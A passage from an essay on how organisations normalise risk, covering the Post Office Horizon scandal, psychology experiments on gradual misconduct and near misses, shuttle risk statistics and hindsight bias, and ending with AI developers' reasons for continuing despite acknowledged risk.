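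Two documents from 2010 show staff considering what would happen if they admitted doubts about Horizon. In August a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote a report defending the system. One of his arguments against an independent review was that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and that any sign the Post Office doubted its own system would halt prosecutions and raise questions about earlier ones. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met about a fault that had caused discrepancies at dozens of branches. Their notes record a concern that the fault could affect court cases and help branches blame Horizon.

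Ismay may have believed Horizon was reliable, but his argument against a review would have been just as strong if Horizon were unreliable, so it fails the test of a good reason. Arguing against a review also resembles what people did in the experiments where they avoided learning how their choices would affect others, though here the people affected could go to prison. A few weeks after the meeting about the fault, a jury relied on Horizon data to convict Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster from Surrey, of theft. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

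In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, concluded that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell the courts about faults he knew of in the Horizon software. Clarke wrote that this put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. The next month he wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes of meetings about problems with Horizon. The Post Office stopped using the witness but did not give Clarke's advice to the people it had already convicted. It went on defending Horizon until 2019, when a High Court judge compared its position to maintaining that the earth is flat. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions together and ruled that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure were an affront to the conscience of the court.

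About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that compensation for 14,000 people had exceeded £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026.

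The official account of who was to blame is not finished. The July 2025 volume dealt mainly with the suffering and the compensation. The July 2026 *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* said that five more volumes were still some months away. Williams has to warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies, and he may then change or drop criticisms. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives have interviewed 12 of the suspects under caution, but prosecutors have not yet decided on charges.

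We can already say that not everyone at the Post Office knew that the victims were innocent. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, describes the scandal as choices by many people over two decades. An investigator in 2003 who had only heard that Horizon was reliable probably made an honest mistake. It is much harder to say that of anyone who read Clarke's advice and then kept it from the people whose convictions depended on the witness.

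### How the excuses differ

| Case | Main reason for carrying on | How long people relied on it | Who bore most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon | A "bladder effect" caused the pressure | A few hours | The crew, then the Gulf coast |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots would correct a fault within seconds | About seven years | Passengers and airline crews |
| Leaded petrol | Nobody had proved harm to the public | About 50 years | Refinery workers, then the public |
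| Horizon | The software was reliable, so the sub-postmaster must be at fault | About 20 years | Sub-postmasters and their families |

Excuses lasted longest when the evidence against them was slow to appear or hard to recognise. Anderson's explanation, the bladder effect, was wrong because the well was already leaking, and the crew found out the same evening. Lead did its damage slowly, and few people could connect a child's difficulties at school with the traffic outside. Horizon's errors were even harder to detect, because a false loss looked exactly like a theft. When an excuse lasts for years, more people also have to be convinced of it. Anderson had to convince a few tired men once, while the Post Office had to convince new managers, lawyers and juries year after year, so its excuse became a standard answer that people could give without having thought about it.

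It is easiest to believe that people were sincere when they exposed themselves to the danger. But sharing a risk doesn't guarantee that decision-makers will see it. The men on the rig accepted a poor explanation of the test results even though their own lives depended on getting the test right. Boeing's managers, the sellers of leaded petrol and the Post Office's lawyers mostly put other people at risk. They could have been just as sincere, but we can't infer that from their willingness to go ahead.

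In three of the cases, some people also withheld or destroyed information, or gave a misleading impression. Excuses alone don't explain this, because a person who believes an excuse has no obvious need to hide the facts behind it. Hiding them suggests that he expected others to find the excuse inadequate. This also differs from structural secrecy, which doesn't require anyone to hide anything.

Concealment does not prove amoral calculation either. Someone at Boeing could have dishonestly kept quiet about MCAS to save the cost of simulator training and still sincerely believed, wrongly, that the aircraft was safe. To show that he knowingly accepted deaths, we would need evidence of how great he thought the risk was, which the published records rarely contain.

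When a few people conceal something, they can also lead many others to make honest mistakes. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual had an outdated description of it. The jurors who convicted Seema Misra had not heard about the fault that Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a few weeks earlier.

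## Experiments on small steps and near misses

Investigators cannot rerun a disaster to see what would have happened without the excuse. NASA's managers judged the O-rings after years of smaller damage, so we don't know how they would have judged the worst damage if it had come first. Experimenters can make this kind of comparison by leading one group to a large breach in small steps and offering another group the same breach at once, or by telling two groups about the same decision but changing how luck affected the outcome. The results are mixed on whether small breaches lead to larger ones. The evidence is better that people treat a lucky escape as a success.

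### Cheating a little, then a lot

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people who have cheated for a small reward become more willing to cheat for a large one. Participants solved problems over three rounds. One group could cheat in every round, for 25 cents a problem in the first and $2.50 in the last. The other group could cheat only in the last round, also for $2.50 a problem. According to the researchers' figures, quoted in Big Think, 50 per cent of the first group cheated in the first round and 60 per cent in the last, compared with only about 30 per cent of the second group in the last round. The odds of cheating for the large reward were therefore about 3.5 times as high among people who had already had chances to cheat for smaller ones.

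The researchers attribute the difference to what Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. But people in the first group who had cheated twice also knew by the third round that nobody had stopped them, which would have made them more willing to cheat again even if their conscience hadn't changed. Quiet weeks affect the manager with the broken tank alarm in the same two ways, and we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

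People may also cheat more when they know it is their last chance. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses this "cheat-at-the-end effect" alongside the slippery slope. Last-chance cheating could explain some of the rise from 50 to 60 per cent, but not the gap between the groups, because the third round was the last for both. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the team could also prevent cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat.

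In *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) showed eighty volunteers pictures of glass jars full of pennies over many rounds and had them advise an unseen partner on how much money each jar held. In some conditions, the volunteers earned more if the partner's guess was too high. The researchers measured exaggeration by comparing the volunteers' advice with estimates they gave when they had no reason to mislead. When exaggerating benefited the volunteers themselves, they exaggerated more as the rounds went on.

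Some of the volunteers did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, fell as they went on lying for their own benefit. According to the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a larger fall from one round to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty in the round after. The researchers interpret this to mean that lying feels bad at first and people get used to it. That is plausible, but the scanner measured brain activity, not feelings. Raliza Stoyanova of the research funder Wellcome told Neuroscience News, in *How Lying Takes Our Brains Down a ‘Slippery Slope’*, that it would take more work to show whether a blunted emotional response was involved.

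One of the four authors was Dan Ariely of Duke University, whose other research has had serious problems. In 2021 a journal retracted a 2012 paper he wrote with Francesca Gino, Max Bazerman and two others, because someone had fabricated the data in an experiment with an insurance company. Ariely supplied the data but denies fabricating it. Nineteen laboratories with 4,674 participants also failed to reproduce his well-known 2008 finding that people cheat less after listing the Ten Commandments, as Medical Xpress reported in *No evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating behavior*. Neither problem involves the penny jar experiment, and the other three authors worked at University College London, so Ariely's name alone is not a good reason to reject the result.

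A better reason for caution is that a later team looked for the same increase in lying and did not find it. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had 40 people roll a die in private 90 times, with a promised bonus that depended on the numbers they reported. Honest reports would average 3.5. Their reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so they lied, but if anything slightly less as time went on. Garrett's team had based payment on one randomly chosen round, so Reis and colleagues also tried that with 46 new participants and again found no reliable increase.

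This was not a direct replication, because the participants also had to memorise strings of letters while they rolled. The dice may also matter, because someone who rolls a two and reports a six knows it is a lie, while someone who exaggerates the value of a jar by 50 pence can believe it was an honest guess. If, as Ziva Kunda argued, people need an ambiguous case to talk themselves into something, small steps may lead to more dishonesty with jars than with dice. Accepting slightly more wear on a machine part is more like guessing the value of a jar than reporting a roll.

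### The reviewer who does not notice

The people who approved shuttle flights were mostly judging other people's work, and a well-known set of experiments studied this situation. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people, mostly students, to approve or reject estimates of how much money was in a jar. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true value.

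The jars always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14 in the eleventh. The others saw estimates that rose by roughly 40 cents a round until they reached $14, and that were more than 10 per cent too high by the fourth round. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. The difference was about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

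Greed could hardly explain the approvals, because approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but carried a one in ten chance of a $5 penalty, an average loss of 50 cents. In a second experiment, 74 people went through 12 such rounds and then made their own estimates. These averaged $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The slow rise seemed to have changed how much money people saw in the jar, but not nearly enough to make $14 look right.

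This would be strong evidence for Diane Vaughan's account of a limit that moves with each approval, but we can no longer rely on it. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in other papers, which she denies. Her collaborators record who handled the data in each joint paper on the website Many Co-Authors. Bazerman reports there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments in this paper and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025 he added that a direct replication of a representative experiment, in which he took part, did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

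Reviewers may still be bad at noticing gradual change, even though the replication failed. NASA's paperwork shows the acceptable amount of damage rising from one review to the next, and that evidence doesn't depend on the penny-jar experiment. But the paperwork can't show whether NASA's reviewers would have rejected the same damage if it had appeared all at once, which the experiment had seemed to settle.

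### Taking the large bribe at once

In Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues' *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), people offered a large bribe more readily when no smaller one had come before it. Eighty-six students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for public contracts over five rounds. A computer played the official, who gave each contract to the higher bidder and split it if the bids were equal.

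Half the students could invite the official on a private holiday, which secured them an advantage in all later rounds. The other half could first invite him to a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the holiday to get it in all of them. Both routes cost the same overall. Jacobs reports in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the holiday was available at once. For example, if 20 per cent of the gradual group had given the large bribe, about 55 per cent of the abrupt group would have done so.

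The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports that the team found the same pattern in three more experiments. One paid players real money according to their winning bids, and another used real people in every role. Participants rated the severe bribe as less moral than the mild one, so they knew what they were doing. The researchers suggest that one bad act is easier to justify than two, because each new one threatens people's view of themselves as honest.

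Part of the difference may come from the number of decisions. In the gradual version, a student seems to have had to agree to the banquet and then to the holiday, so the result would count only those who agreed both times. If 60 per cent of people agree each time they are asked, 60 per cent will give the large bribe in one step but only 36 per cent in two. In the cheating experiment, everyone faced the last temptation whatever they had done before, so it measured how all of them behaved at that point.

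The students in the bribery game also knew that they were corrupting an official, and the large bribe was attractive in itself. An engineer who accepts a slightly worn part doesn't see it as a step towards disaster, and he is never offered the option of causing the disaster in a single step. The result therefore applies best to deliberate misconduct, such as price-fixing or fraud, where it is a good reason not to assume that every large offence began with a small one. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, published in December 2025, still treats the slippery slope as real but studies when it disappears, including whether that depends on how satisfied people are with their pay.

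### Standing by a failing choice

Small steps can also commit people to a course of action because they don't want to have been wrong. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students run a company on paper. Some chose which of its two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. Others were told that a previous manager had made that choice. Each student then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

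Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the same division about $13 million of the new money. The other groups averaged between about $8 million and $9.5 million. A struggling division's possible need for more money can't explain the result, since students who had inherited a failing division gave it much less. Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their first decision, and he called the pattern escalating commitment.

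*Preference-Based Escalation* (2009), by Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, offers a less embarrassing explanation. People who choose a division usually have reasons to prefer it, and one set of bad results may not overturn them. Many of those who inherit the choice would have picked the other division from the start. When the researchers took these preferences into account, being responsible for the first decision no longer made a difference. If the plant manager is defending his reputation, a new manager would reconsider the broken alarm without that motive, but if he simply trusts gauges, a successor with the same training might trust them too.

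*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, found that responsibility for the first decision tended to increase commitment across many experiments. The evidence on sunk costs, meaning money or effort that people can't get back, is less consistent. FORRT's *Failed replications*, a list kept by a network for open research, includes two papers on sunk costs, each with one failed replication. Even a strong tendency would not hold for everyone. The Thiokol engineers, for example, turned against launching Challenger.

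### A good decision or a lucky one

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds no information about whether the decision was sensible. It differs from hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in five experiments with students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988).

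In one of their cases, a surgeon decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and might lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Students rated the same decision higher when they read that the man had recovered than when they read that he had died.

Judging by results is often sensible, because if we don't know a surgeon's reasons, a death is some evidence that they were poor. Baron and Hershey removed this justification by giving the students the information the surgeon had. With a death rate of 8 per cent, about one patient in 12 will die even if every decision to operate is right, so a single death is no reason to rate the surgeon lower. Most of the students agreed in principle that the outcome should not count, but it still affected their ratings.

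Aiyer, Feldman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person saw only one of the two outcomes, and the effect was larger than in the original. It also appeared among people who had said that outcomes should not matter. The evidence is weaker for judgements of whether an act was ethical. Gino, Shu and Bazerman found outcome bias in those judgements in 2010, but Li, Moore and colleagues, again including Bazerman, failed to confirm it in the main analysis they had registered in advance for *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (2025).

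Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley applied the idea to near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants were students, NASA employees and contractors. They read about Chris, a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft who was short of time, skipped a review by other engineers and did not investigate a possible design flaw. The story had three endings:

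- **Success:** the spacecraft worked without any problem.
- **Near miss:** the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun.
- **Failure:** the flaw caused the same problem, and the spacecraft was lost because it happened to be facing another way.

Chris made the same decisions each time, and only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Yet participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure. They should have rated Chris lower after the near miss than after the success, because the near miss showed that the flaw was real. Participants who worked in the space industry made the same mistake.

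Dillon and Tinsley then asked whether a near miss changes what people do next. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to decide whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. They all knew the odds of damage, but those who had also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They seemed to feel that the risk was smaller, even when they gave much the same odds as everyone else.

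That finding makes NASA's records harder to interpret. A manager who writes down that a leak could destroy the shuttle may still feel safe enough to launch. Asking him for a probability would not reveal that feeling.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that some near misses make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), they distinguish near misses that people remember as disasters that did not happen from those they remember as disasters that almost happened. People who had escaped a hurricane without damage were less inclined to protect themselves against the next one, but they were more inclined to do so when the story of the escape included a visible sign of how close the damage had come.

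The same event can often fit either description. After the cold flight of January 1985, NASA could truthfully say that the secondary O-ring had held, which makes the joint sound tough, or that the primary had let hot gas through, which makes it sound close to failing. Reviewers relied on the first description before the next launches.

### How much 24 safe flights can prove

The plant manager's quiet weeks were weak evidence of safety, and we can calculate how much a longer run of successes proves. Suppose that each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in a loss and that the flights don't affect one another. The chance of *n* safe flights in a row is then

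(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest risk that the record leaves reasonably possible, we look for the value of *p* at which such a good record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening. This is the 95 per cent upper bound. The shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before Challenger, so

(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.117

The record was therefore compatible with a risk as high as 11.7 per cent, or about one loss in every nine flights. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained a quick approximation, the rule of three, to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After *n* successes and no failures, the upper bound on the risk is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The rule gives 12.5 per cent for 24 flights and becomes more accurate as the number of flights grows.

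| Flights without a loss | 95 per cent upper bound on the risk per flight | About one loss in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 4 flights |
| 24 (before Challenger) | 11.7% | 9 flights |
| 87 (between Challenger and Columbia) | 3.4% | 30 flights |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 334 flights |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% | 100,000 flights |

NASA's managers told Richard Feynman that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. To establish that from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. At the shuttle's average of four or five launches a year, that would have taken more than 60,000 years.

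The true risk could have been far lower than this upper bound, but the 24 safe flights were weak evidence of whether it was low or high. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79 per cent if the risk was 1 in 100, as the working engineers thought, and almost 100 per cent if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers thought. The record was therefore only about 1.27 times as likely under the managers' figure. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should have ended up only 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure.

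A manager could reply that he had other reasons for confidence, such as tests of each component. This is a fair answer, and claims of very low risk in aviation have to be supported that way, because nobody can wait for 300,000 flights. But then the safety case depends on the tests, and when they go badly he can't rely on the past flights instead.

The calculation also assumes that all the flights were alike, but none of the 24 had taken off in cold like that forecast for Challenger. Their safe record therefore put no upper limit on the risk of launching in such cold.

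Near misses are useful here because they happen more often than disasters and provide information that a count of safe landings leaves out. From February 1984 onwards, six of the 15 shuttle flights had heat damage or leakage in a field joint. If, for illustration, one damaged flight in ten ended in a loss, the overall risk would be 4 per cent per flight, but there would still be a 54 per cent chance of no loss in 15 flights. A manager who counts only landings therefore sees a perfect record. Counting damaged joints gives engineers a reason to ask what keeps the damage from getting worse, which they can investigate in a laboratory without waiting for a shuttle to be lost.

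### From the laboratory to the launch pad

Most of the participants were students who stood to gain or lose a few dollars. We can't be sure how they would behave with lives at stake, because that experiment would be unethical. High stakes could make people more careful, since an engineer whose mistake might kill seven astronauts has more reason to check than a student guessing at pennies. But the pressure to carry on is also much greater outside the laboratory. Thiokol's managers were dealing with a major customer and had a contract to lose, unlike the participants. Köbis and colleagues did find the same pattern with real payments as with imaginary ones, though the real payments were small.

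Engineering expertise could make people better or worse at judging near misses. NASA staff judged Chris much as the students did, so working in the space industry does not protect people from treating luck as skill. But they judged him from a short written story. Real engineers can open the joint, measure the damage and test a cold ring between metal plates, and Thiokol's engineers became worried because they did these things. Engineers also know technical arguments that students don't, so they can argue more convincingly for whichever conclusion they prefer.

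Participants in most of these experiments decided alone, but organisations mostly decide in groups, and some evidence suggests that people behave worse in groups. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (Weisel and Shalvi, 2015), pairs of people rolled dice and were both paid if their reported numbers matched. Chance would produce a match about one time in six, but the pairs reported one about four times in five. Lying may have felt like cooperation because it could also help the partner. However, the pairs had no one whose job was to object, whereas NASA had reviewers, even if they were not independent enough.

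The greatest difference between the experiments and real organisations is probably time. An experiment usually lasts about an hour, with seconds or minutes between steps, while O-ring damage built up over more than four years. Köbis suggested that people may be especially reluctant to repeat a corrupt act when the decisions come in quick succession. If months pass between them, the second act might feel less like a repetition. Newcomers may also take the second step without having had to justify the first. Escalation could therefore be stronger in organisations than in the laboratory. But years also give people time to investigate, change their minds and repair the fault.

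Airline records cover expert staff working over long periods with real stakes, all of which experiments lack. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved their safety after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. The researchers could not assign near misses to airlines at random, so other differences between the incidents may explain part of the result. But it fits what Dillon and Tinsley had found in laboratory experiments with students.

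## How common the pattern is, and how far hindsight exaggerates it

Most research on normalised deviance starts from an accident, although airlines keep records of ordinary flights too. Starting from accidents helps explain how people came to accept a danger, but it is much less useful for finding out how many others accepted similar dangers and came to no harm.

### Thirty-three papers

The broadest survey of this research, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), covers oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare, rail and a few other industries. The researchers searched four databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and close variants, and found 147 papers. They excluded papers on unrelated subjects or on industries without physical danger, such as finance. They also dropped four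 that discussed only the shuttle disasters and 20 whose full text they could not get. After some further exclusions, 33 remained.

The lead author read these papers, picked out the passages about normalised deviance and sorted them into seven themes: growing used to risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures or workplaces, leadership, culture, the absence of bad consequences, and the response to early warnings. Production pressure appeared in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. To free the operating room sooner, for example, clinicians may disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient is fully awake. On some railway journeys, drivers pass one cautionary signal after another and never a clear one, so they come to take the signals less seriously.

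Growing used to risk is central to the model that Sedlar and colleagues built from these themes, but only 16 of the 33 papers mention it. It appears in 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries, 3 of the 14 on healthcare and 5 of the other 10.

Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence from every sector it examined, and infer that the pattern comes from the structure of organisations that manage risk under competition. The review is too weak to support that. Thirteen of its 33 papers are conceptual and report no new data, including the only one on nuclear power. Most of the others rely on accident reports, malpractice claims or case studies. One person did all the coding, and the team did not rate the quality of the papers, because the usual checklists don't suit conceptual work. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their model preliminary and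 untested.

A bigger problem is that the review included only papers that used the concept, and researchers mostly write about normalised deviance where they think they have found it. Its appearance in every industry therefore shows that people find the idea widely applicable, but not how many organisations it describes.

### The checks that crews skipped

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, during a failed takeoff, killing all seven people on board. The crew had left on the gust lock, which holds the flight controls still while an aircraft is parked. The manufacturer required pilots to move each control through its full range before takeoff, which would have revealed the lock, but the crew did not do this. Investigators found that the crew had skipped the complete check on 98 per cent of the aircraft's previous 175 takeoffs.

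The investigators asked a trade association, the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), to find out how often other crews did the same, a step that accident inquiries often skip. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check on 15.62 per cent of flights and none of it on 2.03 per cent. Together, these were 25,381 flights, or nearly 18 per cent, and NBAA mentions no accident on any of them.

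The Bedford crew were therefore unusual in how often they skipped the check, but plenty of other people skipped it too. We can't tell from the average whether most crews skipped it occasionally or a few skipped it constantly. The true rate across business aviation may be higher, because only about one operator in 100 monitored its flight data, and those that did were probably more careful. But NBAA counted a check as partial if the crew missed even one control, and many partial checks would probably still have revealed a gust lock.

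The rate stayed much the same over the three years, though it should have risen if small breaches tend to grow. It averaged 17.66 per cent up to the final accident report in September 2015 and 17.58 per cent in the three months after it. The share of flights with no check at all fell after the crash, from 2.80 to 1.47 per cent, but was back to about 2 per cent by the end of 2015. The crash may not explain the whole fall, because these flights had been most common in January 2013, long before it happened. Skipping checks looks like a stable habit that the crash barely changed, even though it killed seven people. Crews may have drifted into the habit in earlier years, which the data does not cover. Flight data also can't show why a pilot skipped a check, so we don't know how many had an excuse and how many forgot.

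Counting broken rules is also a poor way to compare workplaces. *Violations and migrations in health care* (Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues, 2006) points out that people can only violate rules and defences that exist, so frequent violations may be a sign of a very safe system. A hospital with 1,000 rules will probably record more violations than one with ten, but it may still be safer. The paper adds that most violations have limited consequences for safety, which is partly why organisations tolerate them.

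### What the inquiries leave out

The Bedford case is valuable because somebody looked at the flights that landed. Most inquiries examine only organisations that failed.

Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 100,000 organisations do something hazardous and that 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, will have a disaster. Inquiries find drift in 80 of the 100, which looks damning. But suppose that 60 per cent of the other 99,900 have drifted as well. That is 59,940 organisations where nothing happened, so the risk for an organisation that shows drift is

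80 ÷ (80 + 59,940) ≈ 0.0013

This is about 1.3 in 1,000. Someone who discovers that an organisation has drifted should raise their estimate of the risk by only a third. The result depends heavily on the 60 per cent, which no inquiry measures:

| Share of disaster-free organisations that show drift | Risk with drift | Risk without drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9 in 1,000 | 0.2 in 1,000 |
| 60% | 1.3 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 |
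| 80% | 1.0 in 1,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 |

The 100 inquiry reports would be identical in all three cases, even though drift is a serious warning in the first case and no warning in the last.

If the middle row is right, drift is a poor predictor of disasters but could still be a major cause of them. In that row, organisations with drift have about 2.7 times the risk of those without. If drift is responsible for the whole difference, ending it everywhere would cut the number of disasters from 100 to about 50. But organisations that drift may also be poorer or busier than others, and those conditions could cause accidents by themselves. We would have to rule that out even if we knew the missing percentage.

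The calculation also treats drift as something an organisation either has or lacks. A crew that skips one check in six and a crew that skips nearly all of them would both count as drifting, though the second is much more likely to take off with the lock on. Researchers would learn more by measuring how far practice has moved from the standard.

### Reading with the ending known

Readers of an accident report know the outcome, which the people involved could not know at the time. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested what difference this knowledge makes. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

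In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who were not told the result gave the British, on average, a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those told that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Other groups were told that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in one of two kinds of stalemate. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In every one, students who had been told of an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, even when the reported outcome was false.

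The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this fact 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. An engineer's worried memo may likewise seem more important once the part it describes has failed.

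Some change of mind is reasonable, because an outcome can teach us something about the situation that produced it. So in the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. In the third, students guessed the answers of others who had not been told the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. The third task is the closest to judging what NASA's managers should have foreseen.

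Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts, two of which failed, in 2024 and 2025. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), followed the second experiment closely with 890 participants and found a clear effect. The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers that deal with the bias, in settings that include medical diagnosis and labour disputes. Not all of those papers confirm the bias, but it is probably real even if the original experiments are less dependable than their fame suggests.

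Fischhoff calculated that hearing of an outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If a careful observer beforehand would have put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent, someone reading the inquiry report with this bias would think it had been about 18 per cent. That is a real distortion, but it would not make a remote danger look obvious. The effect could well be larger for disasters, because it was strongest for the outcomes that students had thought least likely, and most industrial accidents are far less likely than any of those. An inquiry report may also describe the events that led to an accident over hundreds of pages, while Fischhoff's students read a paragraph.

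Hindsight can make an honest mistake look like an excuse. Once the danger seems plain, an engineer who wrote that the risk was acceptable seems to have been rationalising, and his manager may look like an amoral calculator. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." So when an inquiry concludes that people should have known, as the Horizon inquiry did, we need to ask what else they were hearing at the time and how many equally worrying reports had come to nothing.

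But hindsight affects some kinds of evidence much more than others. It can't change the pressure readings on Deepwater Horizon, or the fact that the pressure in a sound well should have stayed at zero.

### Can drift be found behind any accident?

Almost any organisation has made small changes that would look like drift after an accident. If a different part had failed, an investigator could have picked out different changes and told an equally convincing story. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record their theory needs exists only after a failure, and that the evidence they cite about AI companies is also consistent with organisations learning as they go.

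The theory can also explain observations that seem to contradict it. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study of shuttle missions in which engineers reported fewer anomalies over the flights leading up to each of the two disasters. The researchers concluded that NASA had probably stopped treating familiar faults as anomalies. That may be right, but engineers would also have reported fewer faults if they had fixed them. Several papers in the review argue that adding a new safeguard can lead people to cut corners elsewhere. Few of the healthcare papers mentioned people growing used to risk, and Sedlar and colleagues suggested, among other explanations, that it may be better hidden there. Each of these ideas is plausible, but if more reports, fewer reports, new safeguards and silence can all be signs of drift, it is hard to think of anything that would count against the theory. Fischhoff argued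 more generally that people who underestimate how surprising the past was test their theories very weakly, and so find little reason to change them.

The best reply is that we can read records made before the outcome forwards. The people who signed NASA's shuttle waivers, for example, did not know how the story would end, so hindsight cannot have affected what they wrote. A reader can go through such documents in order, stop at a date before the accident, and check three things:

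- which standard the organisation had set in writing
- whether it had since relaxed that standard
- whether each relaxation followed new evidence about the danger

The answers can contradict the theory. If the limit never moved, or moved only after proper tests, the organisation did not drift, even if it later had an accident.

This removes hindsight from the documents, but hindsight can still affect which documents are chosen. Archives usually open because of a disaster, and a reader who knows which part failed will look for memos about that part. In a fairer test, engineers would look for drift in the mixed records of organisations that had disasters and similar organisations that did not, without knowing which were which. If the true rates were 80 and 60 per cent, as in the invented example, researchers would need roughly 80 organisations in each group for a good chance of detecting the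 difference. Few industries have had 80 well-documented disasters, and companies that have never had one rarely open their files.

The NBAA figures come closest to such a test because they cover thousands of ordinary flights that were not selected by outcome. Researchers could also start from published rules before anything goes wrong, and Barkett and colleagues propose doing this with AI companies' successive safety policies.

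## The reasons AI developers give for going ahead

No AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe its developers warn about, so hindsight can't have influenced their reasons for taking the risk. They also can't claim to be unaware of the risk. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote him in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In May 2023, Altman signed an open letter on the danger of extinction from AI, as did Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) that ignorance therefore can't explain why they carry on.

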